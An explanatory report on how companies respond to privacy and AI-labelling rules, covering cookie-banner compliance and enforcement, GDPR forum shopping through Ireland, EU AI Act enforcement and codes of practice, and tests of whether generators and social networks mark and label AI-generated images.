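The tools also make mistakes. Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand and found that nine in ten of the software's reports of a missing refuse button were correct, but that it failed to detect about a third of the real cases. Dimova and colleagues' archive method detected only about half of the banners a person could find, so its trends are more reliable than its totals.

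### The companies that sell the banners

Many site owners buy a banner from a consent-software vendor such as OneTrust or Cookiebot. The vendor supplies the design, stores each visitor's answer and passes it to the site's advertising partners. In Dimova and colleagues' sample, the share of sites using a vendor rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024. OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google together supplied up to 62% of those sites.

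A banner vendor's default settings can spread one design across thousands of sites whose owners never open the settings page. By 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners had a refuse button, compared with 27% of banners from no known vendor and 13% of those built with Cookies Consent, a free tool. Nouwens and colleagues (2025) calculated that the choice of vendor explained 18% of the variation in compliance. Some of that probably reflects differences between customers, because owners who worry about the law may pick a stricter product.

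Vendors of consent software are paid by websites, which want visitors to consent, so the vendors have little to gain from refusals. Dimova and colleagues note that some sell "consent optimization" and let clients test which version of a banner gets the most acceptances. In 2020, popular vendors' set-up tools still let clients treat browsing as consent, even after the client had set the software to check whether a visitor was in the EU.

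Dimova and colleagues expected vendors to push customers towards lawful designs once regulators acted, but found no sign of this. Refuse buttons spread at a similar pace on sites with and without a vendor, and no major vendor made the button universal. The two studies are compatible if a site's initial design depends on the vendor's default and later changes depend on pressure on the site's owner. Regulators mostly pursue the owner, so a vendor with a bad default is seldom penalised.

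### California's opt-out link

European sites must get users' consent before tracking them. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, instead lets a company sell personal data until the customer objects, but requires it to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on its home page.

*(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (O'Connor, Nurwono and colleagues, 2021) examined 500 of the most popular American websites. Most of those that let people opt out of the sale of their data used a link instead of a banner, and many links led to a form or to a page that steered people towards allowing the sale. In user studies with 4,357 people, such designs reduced the number who opted out, including among people uncomfortable with the sale.

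Maggie Van Nortwick and Christo Wilson (2022), in *Setting the Bar Low*, searched for the link on the million most popular sites. A missing link was not necessarily a violation, because the Act covered only businesses that had revenue above $25 million, held data on at least 50,000 Californian consumers, households or devices, or earned at least half their revenue from selling data. Outsiders can't look up most of these figures, so the researchers first had to work out which sites the law probably covered.

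Companies could also try to avoid the law by reading "sell" narrowly. A shop that let an advertising network collect its customers' data in exchange for better analytics could claim that it had not sold the data. California's attorney general rejected that reading in a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora in 2022, and since 2023 the law has also covered "sharing" data for targeted advertising.

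California has also penalized a tactic used by websites in Europe, making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. In March 2025, its privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because visitors could allow advertising cookies in one step but needed two to turn them off. Two months later, the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because its opt-out tool had not worked for 40 days, and said that buying the tool from a vendor did not excuse the company.

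### What changed behaviour?

On 31 December 2021, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It threatened to fine the companies a further €100,000 each per day if they didn't fix this within three months. The CNIL relied on the ePrivacy Directive, so it didn't have to wait for Ireland's regulator, which leads on GDPR cases against both companies. In April 2022, Google announced a new banner with a "reject all" button, which it introduced across the EU.

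The fine equalled about six hours of revenue for Google's parent company. Google may have cared more about the order and the prospect of further fines than about the amount.

Other sites also added refuse buttons. Across Europe, the share of banners with one in Dimova and colleagues' sample rose from 2.9% in 2018 to 30.7% in 2024, with one of the two biggest increases in 2022. In France, the number of sites with the button grew by 16% by March 2022 and by another 22% by September. The French figures come from only 81 sites, and one of the study's authors works for the CNIL.

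Private complaints also had an effect. In May 2021, the Austrian campaign group noyb confronted the owners of about 500 sites that used OneTrust, and 42% of the sites had fixed their problems by August. The share of OneTrust banners with a refuse button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% by the end of 2022. Part of that increase must have come from the French fines and the general trend.

Researchers disagree about how much enforcement achieved. Dimova and colleagues found that refuse buttons were more common in countries with more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42), and that the link with published regulator guidance was stronger (0.62). Nouwens and colleagues (2025), with a much larger sample, found little evidence that either fines or guidance affected compliance. Both compared countries, which can understate the effect of a fine that also changes websites abroad. If a French decision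 leads sites in Germany and Slovakia to add a button, the difference between France and those countries shrinks even though the fine worked. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases and no national guidance, yet 43% of its banners had a refuse button by 2024, slightly more than in France. The rise in refuse buttons over time is better evidence for enforcement than the differences between countries, though it can't separate the effect of the French fines from that of noyb's complaints or growing public awareness.

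### The industry's reply, and the plans for reform

Website owners can fairly say that regulators have contradicted one another. France's regulator, the CNIL, treats closing a banner as a refusal, but Sweden's doesn't. Denmark's objects to a green "accept" button, while few others have a view on colours. Italy's guidance has discouraged putting "accept" and "refuse" on an equal footing when a visitor first arrives. French trade associations challenged the CNIL's early guidelines, and in June 2020 France's highest administrative court ruled that the CNIL had gone too far with its outright ban on shutting out visitors who refuse cookies.

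None of this explains pre-ticked boxes, which the GDPR explicitly rules out, or tracking after a refusal, which no regulator permits. The button itself is not expensive either. Four of the five vendors in the 2020 UK crawl had at least one client with a minimally lawful banner, so their software could already produce one.

The main cost of offering visitors an honest choice is lost advertising revenue, which may be serious for a small publisher. When Utz and colleagues left the boxes in a consent notice unticked, almost no visitors accepted all cookies, although more accepted than declined when the notice gave them two equal buttons. Patchy enforcement also puts scrupulous publishers at a disadvantage, because they compete for advertisers with rivals that don't offer an honest choice.

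The European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation in 2017 to replace the directive, but gave up on it in 2025 after years of deadlock. In November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus" that would move the cookie rules into the GDPR. Sites would have to offer a one-click refusal and could not ask again for six months. Some low-risk uses, such as counting a site's own visitors, would need no consent. Browsers would eventually send people's choices automatically, though news publishers would not have to obey the signal. The package was still a proposal when Dimova and colleagues published their study in June 2026.

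### Was it gaming?

In France, the guidance and the fines came at different times, which makes their effects unusually easy to separate. The CNIL, the French regulator, published its recommendation in 2020 and ended its grace period in March 2021, but Dimova and colleagues saw no jump in refuse buttons until after the fines. Website owners who were merely confused should have responded to the guidance, so many were probably waiting to see whether the CNIL would enforce the rules.

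Cost and technical failure are also weak excuses for the largest companies. Google already had a one-click "accept", and within months of the French order it added a one-click "reject" for the whole EU. Until then, refusing took several clicks. That fits the definition of gaming, because visitors could technically refuse but the design ensured that few would. The CNIL's decision doesn't prove intent, but companies of that size test their designs and would have known what the extra clicks did.

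Tracking after a refusal is harder to classify. It breaks the rule outright, and the banner hides the breach. Some owners must know this is happening, but others installed a banner, assumed that it blocked everything, and never learned that a video player or a font on the page was setting its own cookies. Bouhoula and colleagues blame a mixture of ignorance and malice. They found that popular sites ignore more refusals, which suggests malice because those sites can afford specialists. But popular sites also carry more advertising code, so they have more ways to fail by accident. Researchers could help to tell the two apart by warning owners, as noyb did, and then crawling the sites again to count how many still track users after a refusal.

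## Can a company choose its regulator or its standard?

France could fine Google and Facebook over their cookie banners because it used the ePrivacy Directive. Under the GDPR, the cases would have gone to Ireland, where both companies have their European headquarters. Whether a company that can choose who judges it will pick the most lenient judge depends on whom it has to convince afterwards.

### Why a weak product needs a tough certifier

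Many companies need an outsider's approval before customers will trust a product. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses which outsider a company should choose. In the model, the company picks a certifier, which examines the product and endorses or rejects it, and customers then decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers care mostly about customers and others sympathise with the company, and customers know which is which. A certifier that cares mostly about customers is more likely to reject the product, but customers trust its approval more.

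Suppose a company wants newspapers to adopt its tool for spotting AI images. Newspapers score what they can see of the tool, such as its price. They can't see its hidden quality, which is equally likely to score anywhere between −10 and +10. They adopt the tool if they expect the two scores to add up to at least zero. A certifier can measure hidden quality and approves any tool that scores above its bar, so the average hidden quality of approved tools is halfway between the bar and 10.

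| Visible score | Average hidden quality needed | Lowest bar that convinces newspapers | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 (approves everything) | 100% |
| −2 | 2 | −6 | 80% |
| −6 | 6 | 2 | 40% |
| −9 | 9 | 8 | 10% |

Each company picks the most lenient certifier that still convinces newspapers, because a stricter one would only raise its risk of rejection. The worse a tool looks, the stricter that certifier has to be. A company can use a more lenient certifier if it makes concessions. If the company with a score of −6 cuts its price enough to raise the score to −4, it can use a certifier with a bar of −2, and its chance of approval rises from 40% to 60%. If the price cut reduces its profit if approved from 10 to 8, its expected profit still rises from 4 to 4.8.

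Customers adopt a product if *a* + E[*b* | approval] + *c* ≥ 0, where *a* is what they can see, *b* is hidden quality and *c* is the value of any concession. The certifier approves it if *a* + *b* + *c* + απ ≥ 0, where π is the company's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. With a profit of 10 and no concession, the tool at −2 needs a certifier with an α of at least 0.8, and the tool at −6 needs one with at least 0.4.

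So a company that chooses a friendly certifier may simply have a product that needs little extra proof. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the model on nearly 60 organisations that endorse technical standards. Organisations that were friendlier to the companies behind a technology asked those companies for fewer concessions, and more mature technologies tended to go to friendlier organisations, as the model predicts.

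They also found that organisations that required companies to license their patents for free were less likely to require disclosure of those patents than organisations that allowed a "reasonable" fee. Users who won't have to pay have less to fear from a patent that turns up later. These are correlations across organisations, so they don't show that any particular company chose an organisation for its rules.

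This logic fails in several situations. If newspapers trust every badge equally, a strict certifier's approval is worth no more than a lenient one's, and even the tool at −9 can go to a certifier that approves everything. Shoppers were in a similar position if they didn't realise that cereal makers were stopping just short of Chile's limits. Customers may also never hear about rejections. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) analyses certifiers that keep failed applicants secret, partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma. A company can then fail with a strict certifier and move on to a more lenient one without customers knowing.

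The choice of certifier also matters less where there are few of them. Chiao and colleagues showed that a friendly certifier with little competition can demand large concessions, while a tough one may ask for less to attract strong technologies. In their data, friendliness and concessions were less closely linked in fields with few certifiers.

The model fits regulators worst. A regulator's clearance has legal force whether or not customers respect it, so a company loses little by having a lenient regulator. To stop companies from choosing, the law can specify which regulator is responsible, but a company may still be able to arrange its affairs so that the rule assigns it the regulator it prefers.

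### Ireland and the one-stop shop

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates across the EU has one lead regulator. This is the regulator in the country of the company's main establishment, usually its EU headquarters if it makes decisions about personal data there. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned. If they object and the lead regulator doesn't accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board can settle the dispute with a binding decision.

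Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X all have their main EU establishment in Ireland, which has about 1% of the EU's population. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* notes that the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), received 315 valid cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that the DPC issued nearly €531 million of the €1.1 billion in GDPR fines across Europe that year. Almost all of the DPC's total was one €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring Europeans' data to China.

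The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its total fines since May 2018 at €4.04 billion. Other authorities deserve credit for a good part of that sum, because they used the Board to overrule Irish drafts:

| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices | Fine of €30–50 million | €225 million, September 2021 |
| Facebook's personalised adverts | Fine of €28–36 million; Facebook could rely on its contract with users | €210 million, January 2023; it could not |
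| Facebook's data transfers to the United States | No fine | €1.2 billion, May 2023 |

The final fines in these three cases total about €1.6 billion, or 40% of the Irish total, while the DPC's drafts would have imposed €86 million at most. The cases aren't a fair sample of Irish decisions, because a case reaches the Board only if another authority objects. The DPC also had legal reasons for its drafts, and a regulator can sincerely read the law more narrowly than its counterparts do. But when the Board told the DPC to investigate Meta's use of data more widely, the DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul the instruction, and lost in January 2025.

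The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it regards as a sign of growing consensus (McCann FitzGerald, *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*). Irish drafts may have become stricter, or other authorities may object less. Ireland's fines of €652 million in 2024 (Irish Examiner, *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*), including €310 million for LinkedIn, fit the first explanation better.

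Delay is the stronger criticism of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The campaign group noyb filed complaints about Facebook's and Instagram's legal basis for adverts on the day the GDPR took effect, and the decisions came more than four and a half years later. *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025) records that the DPC had concluded 82% of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority since 2018. In 2025 it concluded 208 such complaints, fewer than it received.

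Part of the cause is funding. The number of new cases of all kinds rose by 45% in 2025, while the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) funding rose by about €1 million to €29.1 million. That pays for 295 staff, who supervise several of the richest companies in the world. Those companies also go to court, and the DPC reports a rise in litigation over its cross-border inquiries. A fine reaches the Irish treasury only after a court has confirmed it.

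### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

The older companies came to Ireland well before the one-stop shop began in 2018, which makes it less likely that they came for its regulator. Apple opened a factory in Cork in 1980, Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003, and Facebook did the same in 2008. A mild regulator may still have been a small attraction, because a company's location already influenced which national law and regulator it faced under the earlier EU directive. But Ireland had much larger attractions, since it is English-speaking, belongs to the single market and had a corporate tax rate of 12.5%. Tax alone could explain the choice. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, more than three times the total privacy fines the DPC has imposed since 2018.

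Companies that arrived later could consider the one-stop shop when choosing where to set up. After TikTok set up its European operations in Ireland in 2020, the Dutch privacy regulator, which was already investigating the company, had to leave most of the case to the DPC. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. It opened a Dublin office that September and made its Irish company responsible for European users' data in February 2024. Both companies gained a single regulator instead of 27, but they could have done so in any EU country. Dublin also had thousands of people who had worked for Google or Facebook.

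Facebook provides the clearest evidence that the choice of regulator mattered. In April 2018, weeks before the GDPR took effect, it confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one. The GDPR and the DPC would otherwise have covered them. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere, but European regulators couldn't enforce that promise for the users it moved. Tax and language can't explain the move, and neither can a hope that Irish regulators would be lenient, since Facebook took those users away from Ireland.

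Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how companies and governments respond to each other over AI rules, assert that technology companies captured the Irish regulator to prevent GDPR enforcement. They give no figures, and billions of euros in fines suggest that enforcement was not prevented. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that companies mostly went to Ireland for other reasons, then benefited for years from a slow regulator that read the law narrowly.

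A new EU regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027, should reduce the benefit of choosing a slow regulator, at least in cases that begin after the new rules apply. According to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, it sets deadlines from receipt of a complaint to the final decision and gives every country the same procedure for cross-border cases. The authority that receives a complaint must pass it to the presumed lead within six weeks, as Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints* explains, and the Board can settle disputes over who leads. Investigations should normally end within 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The reform doesn't change the main-establishment rule, so companies can still influence which regulator they get.

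### Who enforces the EU's marking rules?

The EU avoided the one-stop shop for the AI Act. Its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, gained sole responsibility for many of the best-known AI products on 2 August 2026, the day the marking duties began. The EU AI Act's *Article 75*, as lawmakers amended it in July, divides the work by type of product and not by the location of the company's headquarters:

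| Who must comply with Article 50 | Example | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider whose system uses its own general-purpose model, or one from the same corporate group | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | AI Office |
| Provider of AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine | Meta, for its assistant in Instagram | AI Office |
| Provider whose system uses another company's model | A start-up whose writing app runs on Claude | National authorities |
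| Deployer that is not part of the provider's group | An advertising agency that posts a deepfake | National authorities |

A large AI company can't avoid the AI Office by moving from Dublin to Luxembourg, although there are exceptions to the Office's role for some uses, such as AI in regulated products, banks and courts. Under privacy law, a company's lead regulator still depends on where it has its main EU base, so one company can face both systems. The AI Office is responsible if X's chatbot Grok produces unmarked images, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is responsible if X uses Europeans' posts to train AI models. The DPC opened an inquiry into that use of posts in 2025.

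A start-up that builds on someone else's model can't avoid enforcement by choosing a lenient regulator either. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority that finds a system in breach can order the company to correct it. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system on its own market. It must then tell the other countries and the Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and if one does, the Commission decides. Regulators in Spain or Germany can therefore still restrict or withdraw an app from a country with a lenient regulator.

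Deployers have more room for forum shopping. An advertising group with offices in ten countries might publish its AI clips through the office in a country where nobody checks labels. Some countries may not check for a while, because governments were late in setting up their enforcement systems, as the European Union acknowledged in the July amendments. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, which may help viewers in other countries, but only if the authority that receives the complaint has the staff to act.

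Centralisation stops companies from choosing their regulator, but it also gives countries less power to correct that regulator if it is slow or worried about a trade dispute with the United States. When Ireland proposed a small fine for WhatsApp, other countries could force a larger one. If the AI Office does nothing about an unmarked chatbot, a national authority can ask it to act. The Office must reply within four months, but it can refuse if it gives reasons.

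### Signing a code, or refusing

AI companies can still choose how they prove that they comply. The EU has two voluntary codes, one from July 2025 on general-purpose models and one from June 2026 on marking and labelling.

| | 2025 general-purpose AI code | 2026 transparency code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Model documentation, copyright, serious risks | Marks and labels on AI content |
| What a company can sign | Any of three chapters | A section for providers, one for deployers, or both |
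| Signatories | 26 at first | 266 by 18 November 2026 |
| Meta | Refused | Signed the provider section |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Not on the list |
| Amazon and IBM | Signed | Not on the list |

Meta refused to sign the 2025 code, saying that it restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google signed but complained that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

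The 2026 code leaves less scope for this kind of selection. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company must accept all the commitments in a section, so a provider can't adopt signed metadata and refuse the watermark. It can withdraw later, as Danone did from Nutri-Score when its grades fell, but it then loses the benefits of signing.

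The European Commission's list of signatories, updated on 18 November, has 103 organisations for the provider section and 219 for the deployer section, and 56 signed both. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta signed only as providers. Signatories of the deployer section include advertising agencies, news sites in Greece and Lithuania, the airline Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Apple, Adobe, TikTok, Midjourney, Stability AI and the voice company ElevenLabs were listed for neither section.

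Absence from the list is weak evidence of whether a company marks its content. Adobe, for example, co-founded C2PA and has promoted Content Credentials for years. Amazon and IBM accepted the 2025 code, so they evidently don't object to EU codes in general. A company may be waiting, may think its own documentation is good enough, or may not want to commit to a method it can't yet apply to every product.

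Meta probably signed the 2026 code but not the 2025 one because the 2026 code was easier to accept, much as food companies displayed their star ratings when they were good. The 2025 code covers copyright and training, where a written commitment could be awkward for a company defending lawsuits over the books it trained on. The 2026 code mainly requires the kind of marks Meta already used on images from its own AI tools, and Meta had joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024. Its choice was selective, but it wasn't gaming, because the AI Act binds Meta equally in both areas.

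Signing a code gives a company a recognised way to prove compliance. The Commission said that in enforcing the rules against signatories of the 2025 code, it would focus on whether they followed the code. Signatories of the 2026 code can rely on it before any EU authority, wherever they are based, which should appeal most to a small provider that could otherwise face several national authorities. A company that refuses to sign faces extra paperwork and more questions from regulators, but this may be a small burden for one that has hundreds of lawyers and wants to keep its options open.

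Under Lerner and Tirole's model, companies with the least reputation should value an outside endorsement most. About half of the 190 or so organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent, which is consistent with the model. But small companies may simply prefer following a ready-made method to paying somebody to design one. Most consumers have never heard of either code, so companies mainly need the endorsement to persuade regulators and business customers.

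### When does arbitrage provoke tighter rules?

Exploiting differences between rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage, can backfire if governments respond. In the sequence Lancieri and colleagues describe, a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. Finally, a company can leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion costs more than compliance or if they fear that the government will step up enforcement.

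An example with invented figures shows how likely a stricter rule has to be to deter a company from using a loophole. Suppose that complying with a marking rule costs the company €10 million a year and using the loophole costs €2 million, but the cost rises to €30 million if the government responds with a stricter rule. If the probability of that response is *p*, the loophole costs 2(1 − *p*) + 30*p* million euros on average, which is less than €10 million as long as *p* is below two-sevenths, or about 29%. A company that expects governments to be too slow or divided to respond will therefore use the loophole.

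The government makes a similar calculation. Escalating is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of enforcement plus the expected loss from companies leaving. The EU can escalate fairly safely because few companies would give up such a large market. If a small country tightens its marking rule on its own, AI companies might launch there last, or not at all, so it has more reason to tolerate evasion or wait for its neighbours.

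Arbitrage is also more likely to provoke a response when the harm falls outside the country that tolerates it. Delays by the Irish regulator affected people in Germany, France and Austria, whose regulators had the votes to overrule Ireland. Other governments then changed the system. The Digital Services Act of 2022 gave the European Commission direct supervision of the largest platforms, partly because several governments didn't want to depend on Ireland again. The GDPR procedure reform and the AI Office's exclusive powers followed.

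But the response was slow. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and its procedural reform will apply nearly nine years later. By then a company that used the loophole will have benefited from delay for years, and the stricter system will apply equally to rivals that never used it. Because the company gets all of the gain from arbitrage but bears only part of the burden of tighter rules, the threat of those rules deters it less than the example suggests.

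Governments can also respond by loosening their rules. Lancieri and colleagues argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that accepting different rules invites arbitrage, while closing the gaps can split the world into separate markets. They expect fragmentation to prevail in areas such as computing power and training data, and they read the American government's turn towards lighter AI rules in 2025 as an invitation to companies to move there. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act strengthened the AI Office but also postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

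## Do AI companies mark their output as the rules intend?

By November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the EU's code of practice that commits AI providers to marking their output. Signing doesn't guarantee that people who see an AI image will be told what it is. Since 2025, researchers and journalists have tested this by generating images and videos, posting them on social networks and counting how many got a label. The networks labelled about one in three in October 2025 and about six in ten in September 2026, though the second test was smaller and used a different mix of generators.

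### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone in Lyon uses a phone app, which runs on another company's AI model, to generate a realistic image of a flooded street. They save the image and post it on a social network. A neighbour who sees the post can rely on a label only if five steps go right.

| Step | How the information gets lost | Who gains if it survives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
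| The model's developer builds in a watermark | It leaves marking to the apps | Viewers, and AI companies that want to keep AI images out of their training data | The developer, in engineering and computing |
| The app adds or keeps a mark | It never switches marking on | Viewers and fact checkers | The app's maker, if customers prefer unmarked images |
| The network stores the upload | Its software drops metadata while processing the file | Other sites where people repost the picture | The network, in bandwidth and privacy checks |
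| The network looks for marks | It doesn't read that format | Viewers | The network, in engineering |
| The network shows a label | It keeps the finding to itself or puts it in the description | Viewers | The network and the person posting, if the label reduces clicks |

If a label depends on five steps and each works 90% of the time, the viewer sees the label only 59% of the time, even though every company has done its part fairly well. A low labelling rate is therefore weak evidence that companies are gaming the rules, and each company can plausibly blame the others.

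Companies rarely benefit from the labelling steps they pay for. A social network that preserves metadata mostly helps its rivals, because the information becomes useful when someone reposts the picture elsewhere. Removing metadata also saves bandwidth and protects privacy, since metadata can reveal where someone took a photograph. OpenAI lists uploads and downloads among the ordinary ways that metadata disappears, so it adds a second signal to its images.

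### Who marked images before the law required it?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators before the EU's duties applied. They used each to generate at least two pictures, a harmless one of a PhD student and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation, inspected each file's metadata and ran every detector they could obtain.

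Nineteen generators (38%) used some kind of hidden mark, but five of those marked only some of their images. Marking was common among companies that had built their own model and rare among the rest:

| Where the generator's model came from | Generators tested | With a hidden mark |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model, as with ChatGPT and Gemini | 10 | 8 |
| Another company's model through an API, as with Bing and Canva | 15 | 6 |
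| Models hosted on the site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Other models under the company's own brand | 15 | 3 |

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose open models power many image apps, used a publicly available watermark with some of their models, but the researchers couldn't find it in many of the apps that ran on those models. The AI Act makes whoever offers the app responsible for marking, so hundreds of small firms have to do what a handful of developers could do for everyone. Some of those firms probably didn't know the watermark existed.

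Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the large companies had their own reasons to add hidden marks. Many of them run social networks or search engines, or train models on pictures from the web, and the marks help them filter out AI images. The fact that they marked images before the law required it is therefore weak evidence of how they will respond to a rule that goes against their interests.

Visible labels do have a downside for these companies, and only two of the ten with their own models used them. Nine of the 50 generators put a visible label on pictures, and five of those nine let users avoid it, by opting out or by paying. StableDiffusionWeb, Monet and WOMBO Dream labelled pictures only in their free versions, which gave users who disliked the label a reason to pay for a subscription. The researchers doubted that this would satisfy the AI Act.

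The 38% figure could be too low. The researchers would have missed any undocumented watermark that the company gave them no way to detect, and they may have lost some metadata where an app had no download button. But six of the 19 generators relied on metadata alone, which is unlikely to survive an upload.

### What happened when journalists posted AI images

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first large test of the later steps in autumn 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

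Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the results. They declined to comment on the record but said labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't answer.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved since the autumn. Whether a post was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device the tester uploaded it from.

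Much of the trouble came from companies writing and reading different formats. According to IPTC, the news industry's standards body, Meta's generator put its mark in an ordinary metadata field that IPTC designed, while OpenAI and Google put the same information inside Content Credentials. Instagram seemed to read the field and ignore Content Credentials, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it could process only OpenAI's version of Content Credentials because Google's was more complex. A Gemini picture on Pinterest or a Meta picture on LinkedIn could therefore appear without a label, even though it carried a valid mark.

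### After the duties began

On 2 August 2026, the EU's and California's laws began to require detectors as well as marks. That month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies whose generators had more than a million monthly visitors, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own company's generator.

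Indicator thought the seven companies seemed to be breaking the law. That was more plausible in California, where the duty applied at once, than in the EU, which gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. A company might also have been relying on the public tool that reads anyone's Content Credentials, since California's revised law lets providers send users to such a tool. A company whose detector doesn't recognise its own images is harder to excuse, though it has a motive to set the detector cautiously, because people complain about false accusations but rarely notice misses.

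*Drowning in AI Slop* reports the first upload test run after the duties began. On 21 September, its researchers made 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street with ten popular generators, posted them from a new account and checked for labels after 24 hours. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a hidden signal that the researchers could read, so nearly all the generators had marked their output. The networks labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

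| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The two tests used different generators, which could partly explain most of these changes, but not Instagram's. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies in the March test. At its old rate of 14%, the chance of labelling all five would be about one in 20,000.

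Content Credentials existed throughout, so Instagram could probably have read them earlier. Meta, which owns Instagram, may have waited until a deadline was close, or its engineers may have needed the time. The nearest deadline for platforms was California's, in January 2027. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labels on deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks but doesn't require them.

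Other results look more like technical failure than policy, since a company with a strategy would probably be more consistent. In March, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video the researchers posted, even though the video had Content Credentials. TikTok labelled a picture from its rival Meta but missed both OpenAI files.

When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read. TikTok was the only network that consistently wrote its label into the downloaded file, where another site could find it. The other networks could presumably do the same, since anyone can use the technique, but they would be spending money to inform a competitor's users.

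### Deepfakes, adverts and Chinese tools

Those uploads were an easy test, because nobody had tried to hide anything. To test ordinary use, the same researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, examined a random 500 by hand and found 75 deepfakes. Of these, 43 came from searches for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and the platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43 (33%). With so few posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

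Nobody knows which step failed in the other 29 cases. The creator may have used a generator that adds no marks, or the platform may have ignored a valid one. Some creators may have deliberately removed the mark, and those who post for personal reasons have no duty to label under the AI Act. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

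Even when a platform applied a label, viewers didn't always see it. On Instagram, 40% of AI labels appeared only in the post's description, as did 18% on YouTube, and someone watching one short video after another will rarely open the description. X and TikTok put all their labels in plain view.

Advertisers are professional deployers, so the EU's duty to label deepfakes applies to them. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The study examined Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands and flagged about one file in eleven as containing AI media. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files carried an AI disclosure.

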